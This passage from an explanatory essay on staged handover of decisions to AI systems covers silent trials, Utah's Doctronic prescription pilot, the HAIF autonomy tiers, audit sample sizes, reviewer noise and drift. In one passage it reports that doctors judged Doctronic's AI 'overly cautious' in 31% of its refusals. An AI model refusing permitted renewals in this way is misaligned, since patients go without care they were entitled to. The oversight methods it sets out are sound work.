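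The planted flaws have to resemble real ones. A forged receipt tests a reviewer more thoroughly than a wrong policy date, which only tests whether they open the file. The flaws should include wrong refusals as well as wrong payments, or staff will learn that refusing is the safe answer. The deployer also needs to plant claims with correct drafts, because otherwise a reviewer who overturned every draft would get a perfect score.

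A bad score is more informative than a good one, because people may behave differently when they suspect a test. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that the results probably overstate how many mistakes reviewers catch on an ordinary day.

Cigna could have tested its reviews by planting claims with errors that appear only in the claim file. At the speed ProPublica reported, a handful would have been enough, since a doctor who never opens the file can't catch such an error. Cigna's medical directors received a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared their PxDx cases. Adding the planted errors each doctor had missed would have given them a reason to slow down, provided Cigna was willing to pay for the extra time.

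## Evidence before a class is handed over, and after

Planted mistakes measure how well reviewers work. Before taking the reviewers away from a decision class, a deployer also needs to know how often the AI is wrong by itself, and it needs to keep checking afterwards. A careful handover has five steps:

1. *Silent trial.* The AI decides real cases, but nobody acts on its answers. Staff decide the same cases as usual.
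2. *Comparison.* Someone examines the cases where the AI and the staff disagree, and a sample of those where they agree.
3. *Narrow release.* The AI decides alone in one small class, such as phone claims under $100.
4. *Random audit.* People check a random sample of the automatic decisions.
5. *Widening or withdrawal.* The deployer extends the class or takes it back, using a pass mark it set before seeing the results.

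*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a guide to AI that learns by trial and error, recommends a similar order for systems that control networks. Tests on stored cases and in simulators come first, and full release comes only after the operator has tested its monitoring and its ability to return to the old system.

### Silent trials

Hospitals also use silent trials. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defines them as trials in which the AI observes live data while its outputs stay hidden from the care team. Hiding the outputs protects patients from an untested system. It also keeps the comparison between the AI and staff fair, because staff who see the AI's answer may copy it.

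*The Integrator Advantage* (2026), which advises small and medium-sized companies, calls the silent trial "the most important discipline" before an AI agent gets more autonomy. The trial can expose corrections that employees make unnoticed. Suppose one courier's delivery dates are always a day late, and the claims handlers adjust for this out of habit. An AI that takes the dates as given will refuse valid claims, and the trial will show this before any customer is affected.

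*AI Autonomy Coefficient (α)* (2025) scores a trial by the share of cases that don't need a human. A person decides each case without seeing the AI's answer, and the case counts as needing a human if the two disagree. If they disagree on 160 of 2,000 cases, the score is 1,840/2,000 = 92%. If the score is below the target, the developers rework the system.

The score is simple to calculate, but it counts every disagreement against the AI, even when the person was wrong, as a comparison with old arbitration awards does. It also misses the cases that both got wrong. The marks are of limited use to a gate, which has to identify such cases later, without a human answer for comparison.

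A silent trial can't show how people will behave once the AI is in charge. For example, nobody splits a false claim into smaller ones to stay under a limit that doesn't exist yet. Organisations have to use the narrow release to test for such behaviour.

### Utah's first 250 patients

In 2026 Utah waived some of its rules so that a company called Doctronic could use AI to renew prescriptions. The AI may renew a drug that a clinician has already prescribed, for 30, 60 or 90 days, but may not handle controlled substances or change a treatment. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases:

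| Phase | Cases | When a doctor reviews them |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Afterwards, every decision |
| Three | Everyone after that | Afterwards, 5–10% of renewals each month |

The first phase is draft-and-sign review rather than a silent trial, because the doctor starts from the AI's decision. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a doctor didn't agree, they asked for more information and a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two doctors approved in 97% of cases.

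The 97% figure is biased in the AI's favour because only the disagreements went to a second doctor, which could raise the figure but not lower it. A fairer test would also send some of the approved renewals to a second doctor. There were few cases, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, though the state has started an independent review. The agreement's review plan lists what to measure, including how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark, so it is unclear whether 91% is good enough.

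Utah has at least not rushed its Doctronic pilot, which was still in its first phase after about seven months. At about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that it knew of no serious safety incidents and had no robust evidence of benefits yet.

The Utah Medical Board (2026) objected that every refill needs a fresh assessment, and that without one, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. A review on the day of the renewal is poorly suited to finding that kind of harm. The agreement requires Doctronic to report any bad outcome it learns of, but a patient whose dose has slowly become wrong may not know there is anything to report.

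### HAIF's tiers

*HAIF*, the February 2026 framework for mixed teams of people and AI, offers a general rule for when to move between its four tiers. In Tier 1 the AI assists a person. In Tier 2 it produces the work and a person reviews all of it before delivery, which corresponds to draft-and-sign review. In Tier 3 people check a sample afterwards, starting at 20% for teams with no history. In Tier 4 the AI works alone within set limits, with periodic audits. Tiers 3 and 4 count as full automation.

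A team picks the tier using *HAIF*'s four criteria: structure, verifiability, demonstrated capability and the consequence of an error. The last three columns give the tier for each level of consequence.

| Structure | Verifiability | Demonstrated capability | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Mature | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| High | High | Established | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| High | Medium | Established | 3 | 2 | 1 |
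| Medium | Medium | Established | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Medium | Medium | Emerging | 2 | 1 | No AI |
| Low structure or low verifiability | | Any | 1 | 1 | No AI |
| Any | Any | Unproven | 1 (pilot) | 1 (pilot) | No AI |

The capability rating can rise only on evidence from lower tiers. An AI that has never done a type of task starts as unproven, however good it is at other things. Promotion takes at least three work cycles in Tier 1, five in Tier 2 and eight in Tier 3, with no critical errors during the evaluation. Demotion is immediate after a critical error or two cycles in a row with too many errors, and any team member can trigger it without approval.

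The rule about evidence is sound, but what it allows depends heavily on how a team rates the consequences of errors. *HAIF* rates errors with financial consequences as high. Read literally, that would keep the $290 phone claim in Tier 2 permanently, with a person approving every payment. An insurer could instead rate it medium, meaning an external error of moderate cost, and eventually move it to Tier 3. *The Integrator Advantage* is stricter and lists autonomous payment among the uses to avoid, alongside dismissing employees. Some insurers evidently disagree, since they already pay small claims automatically, and the cost rule supports doing so for small sums.

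*HAIF* also counts cycles instead of cases. With two-week cycles, a team could reach Tier 3 after 16 weeks. By then it would have seen 80 cases if it handles ten per cycle, or 8,000 if it handles a thousand. Nobody has tested the framework in the field. Its author, Marc Bara, demonstrates it on an invented software team and describes the thresholds as estimates that need calibrating.

### What a clean audit proves

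The number of cases matters because a small audit can easily miss errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* random cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean audit, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

A deployer that finds no errors in *n* cases can say with 95% confidence that the error rate, *p*, is below about 3/*n*. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small.

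| Cases audited, no errors found | Error rate is probably below | Cost at $12 a case |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | $360 |
| 300 | 1% | $3,600 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | $36,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | $360,000 |

A system that is wrong in 1% of cases would pass a 300-case audit without an error only about 5% of the time. If an audit finds no errors, the upper limit on the error rate, at 95% confidence, is about 3 divided by the number of cases, or 1% for 300 cases. If it finds one error, the 3 becomes 4.7 and the limit rises to about 1.6%. With two errors, it becomes 6.3 and the limit is about 2.1%.

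The deployer has to fix the size of the audit in advance. If it keeps drawing new samples of 300 until one has no errors, a system with a 1% error rate has about a 40% chance of passing within ten attempts. The auditors also have to recognise errors when they see them. If they catch only 75% of planted errors, the upper bound on the error rate rises from 3/*n* to 4/*n*, so 300 cases with no errors found support a bound of 1.3% instead of 1%.

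By this rule, 250 clean cases in Utah's first phase would support an error rate below 1.2% for renewals as a whole. But the programme covers 191 drugs, so there would be fewer than two patients per drug on average. Fortune (2026) reports that doctors review the first 250 renewals in each medication category, which would be much better evidence, but the agreement specifies 250 patients in total. Accounts of the second phase also differ. Reviewing all 1,000 patients' renewals could support an error rate below 0.3%. Fierce Healthcare describes a 10% sample, which could only support a rate below 3% if that means 100 cases.

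### Rare errors and small groups

An error rate of 0.1% may be excellent for phone claims but far too high for decisions where an occasional mistake is very expensive. Suppose the system overlooks a fire risk and closes the file, a mistake that costs $50,000. If a $12 review would reliably prevent it, automation is cheaper only when the mistake happens in fewer than 12/50,000 = 0.024% of cases. To show that the rate is this low, a random audit would have to cover about 12,500 cases and find no such mistake.

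A targeted audit takes less work. The deployer can have people read only the files that mention smoke, burns or a battery. This finds more dangerous errors per hour, but it can't measure how common they are across all files, and it misses any file that describes the danger in other words. Invented cases can fill part of the gap by testing whether the system detects a fire risk at all.

For a similar reason, a random sample can miss a high error rate in a small group of customers. If a twentieth of claims are in Portuguese, an audit of 3,000 claims will include about 150 of them. Even if all 3,000 are correct, the error rate for Portuguese claims could be 2%, twenty times the limit for claims overall. The deployer could audit 6,000 claims to get about 300 Portuguese ones, but it would be much less work to sample 300 Portuguese claims directly and audit only those.

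When an audit oversamples a small group, the overall error rate has to weight each group by its real share of claims. Suppose Portuguese claims make up 5% of the total, and an audit of 300 Portuguese and 300 other claims finds error rates of 10% and 1%. The simple average is 5.5%, but the true overall rate is about 0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 1% = 1.45%.

### Outcomes nobody sees

An audit can only count errors that someone can recognise, and some decisions leave no evidence of whether they were right, as when a bank declines a payment or an insurer pays a claim without checking it. The insurer's records will show almost no fraud among the claims it paid automatically, because nobody looked for any. If the insurer then trains a new fraud model on those records, the model will treat the undetected frauds as examples of honest claims.

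An organisation can estimate how often its automatic decisions are wrong by having people check a random sample. Suppose an insurer automatically pays 100,000 claims a year, averaging $200 each. It picks 2% at random and has an investigator phone the claimant, the police and the shop. If 30 of the 2,000 turn out to be false, the rate is about 1.5%, or 1,500 false claims a year costing $300,000. Allowing for chance, the true number is probably between 1,000 and 2,100. The insurer could not have learned this from the claims its model flagged, because those were selected for looking suspicious. If 25 of the 30 false claims came from policies less than a month old, the insurer can add policy age to the rules that decide which claims are paid automatically.

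The lottery makes about 1,970 honest people wait for their money. The insurer could pay first and investigate afterwards, though people who have already been paid are less likely to return a call. Giving the same file to a second reader is cheaper but is a weaker check, because the reader could spot a misread receipt but not an invented theft.

To test its decisions to decline payments, the bank has to let some suspicious ones through. In the earlier fraud example, about 14% of held payments were fraudulent. Releasing 100 of them at random would allow about 14 frauds and cost about $12,700, at $910 each. The bank should bear that loss because it knowingly took the risk with customers' money. It could test only payments under $50 and lose at most about $700, but fraud in small payments may look different from fraud in large ones.

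### How much human deciders disagree

Once a deployer has an error rate for the AI, it needs to compare that rate with the performance of the process the AI would replace, including that process's delays.

Staff can be much less consistent than their managers think. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues call unwanted variation between people judging the same case *noise*. In Contagious' *Expert Perspectives*, Kahneman describes their study at a large insurer, in which many underwriters, who set the price of policies, put dollar values on the same realistic cases. According to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*, the median difference was 55% between underwriters and 43% between claims adjusters. When the researchers asked 828 executives in various industries what difference they would expect between experts, the median answer was 10%.

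Collins explains that the percentage is the gap between two people's figures divided by the average of the two. A difference of 43% could mean that one adjuster would pay $785 for a claim and another $1,215, so the claimant would receive $430 more or less depending on who handled it.

The figures come from judgements about amounts, and handlers probably differ much less on whether a stolen phone was insured. In Utah's pilot, which is newer evidence from a different field, the first doctor questioned 9% of the AI's recommended renewals, and the second doctor approved about two-thirds of those. So the two doctors often disagreed, although these were the doubtful cases and not a random sample.

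If the AI agrees with a handler in 87% of cases in a silent trial, and two handlers agree with each other in 88%, the AI disagrees with a handler only slightly more often than another handler would. A deployer should have two people independently decide some of the trial cases to measure this baseline. Without it, the deployer can't tell whether a disagreement reflects a fault in the AI or ordinary variation among staff.

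An AI can be consistent and still be wrong. If the correct payout is $1,000, an AI that pays everyone $785 has no noise but underpays every claimant, while the two inconsistent adjusters are right on average. Noise audits are attractive because they don't require anyone to know the right answer, but for the same reason they can't detect a mistake that everyone makes.

### When the model or the law changes

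A clean audit applies to the system and cases as they were at the time. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) points out that providers release new model versions, organisations adjust their instructions to the model, and the documents it draws on change. Any of these can invalidate an earlier test. The mix of cases can also *drift*, or shift gradually, for instance when a new kind of fraud spreads.

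Repeating a 3,000-case audit after every update would take a lot of staff time. A quicker first step is to run the new version on the same 3,000 cases and check only the answers that changed. If 40 changed, a handler can check them in two days. A short silent trial on current cases should follow, because the old cases can't show how the new version handles situations that have arisen since.

Even a deliberate improvement needs new evidence. When Doctronic's AI declined to renew a prescription, the reviewing doctors thought it "overly cautious" 31% of the time. Co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. Those cases make up about 9% of all requests (31% of the 28% declined), so approvals could rise from 72% to 81%. The 91% agreement rate would not cover the added approvals, which are the most borderline.

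Under Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, jobseekers must complete certain activities to keep their benefits. A 2022 amendment gave officials more discretion over whether to cut someone off, but nobody updated the largely automated system to include that discretion, iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system* reports. The system cancelled payments to 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024, according to Wong and Mitchell in *Shadows of robodebt as welfare unlawfully cancelled*.

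IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands* reports that the head of the employment department paused the cancellations in July 2024 after learning of the problem. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* later found the cancellations unlawful. In DEWR's *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework*, the department promised compensation and said it would remove automated decision-making where the law requires. An audit that compared the system's decisions with its specification could have found no errors throughout those two years. Auditors have to check decisions against the current law, and someone has to be responsible for noticing when it changes.

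A monthly audit catches gradual drift reasonably well. Suppose a deployer checks 300 random cases a month and the normal error rate is 1%, which means about three errors in a typical month. If the deployer stops automating whenever it finds seven or more errors, it will stop needlessly about once in 30 months. If the error rate rises to 3%, each audit has about an 80% chance of catching the change.

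### Widening and withdrawing

The best-known retreat from automation, by the Swedish payments company Klarna, was smaller than it sounds. In 2024 Klarna claimed that its customer-service chatbot did the work of 700 human agents. *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) reports that Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg in May 2025 that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality". Klarna began recruiting so that customers could always reach a human.

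But the new scheme had only two agents at that point, and a spokesperson told Ivanova that the company was "very much still AI-first". March (2025) reports in *Klarna Isn't Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* that Siemiatkowski soon clarified the remarks, and ITPro adds that the change did not mean mass rehiring. Klarna seems to have repaired its escalation route and kept most of the automation. Its chatbot also answers customers more than it decides cases, so the episode is better evidence about how companies judge automation than about which decisions are safe to automate.

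Utah, by contrast, started again with physician review when it approved an AI from Nolla Health in October 2026 to write initial prescriptions for acne. The review has three stages (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The pilot was one of three new ones that could eventually provide care plans and medication without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). Choosing a first treatment is a different task from renewing an old one, just as commercial disputes differed from construction ones for the American Arbitration Association. Restarting physician review fits *HAIF*'s rule, because Doctronic's results are weak evidence about another company's AI doing another job.

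Deployers are under pressure to widen the class of decisions they hand to AI because the savings are visible at once, while errors take time and effort to find. Competition adds to the pressure. In an IBM survey cited by Ivanova, 64% of 2,000 chief executives said the risk of falling behind drives them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understand the value. But gathering evidence often costs little compared with the savings. If raising a limit from $500 to $1,000 would automate 40,000 more claims a year, it would save $480,000 in reviews, or $40,000 a month. A 3,000-case audit costs $36,000, so a deployer that skips it gains less than one month's savings.

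It also helps if the person who decides whether to hand more decisions to the AI isn't judged on the savings. Utah's arrangement with Doctronic partly achieves this because the state can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, but the state has relied on Doctronic's doctors for most of the evidence.

An organisation can take decisions back from AI only if it still has people to do the work. An insurer that pays 550 claims a day automatically would need about 26 handlers to take them back, at 20 minutes a claim and seven hours a day. If it has let those handlers go, it will be tempted to keep a faulty system running while it recruits. *HAIF* recommends that people regularly do some of the automated work themselves to keep the skill. In its invented example, a developer who has had AI help for a few months admits to not having written a certain kind of test from scratch in three months.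 A deployer could combine this practice with the random audit by having handlers decide the sampled claims themselves, without seeing the AI's answer.
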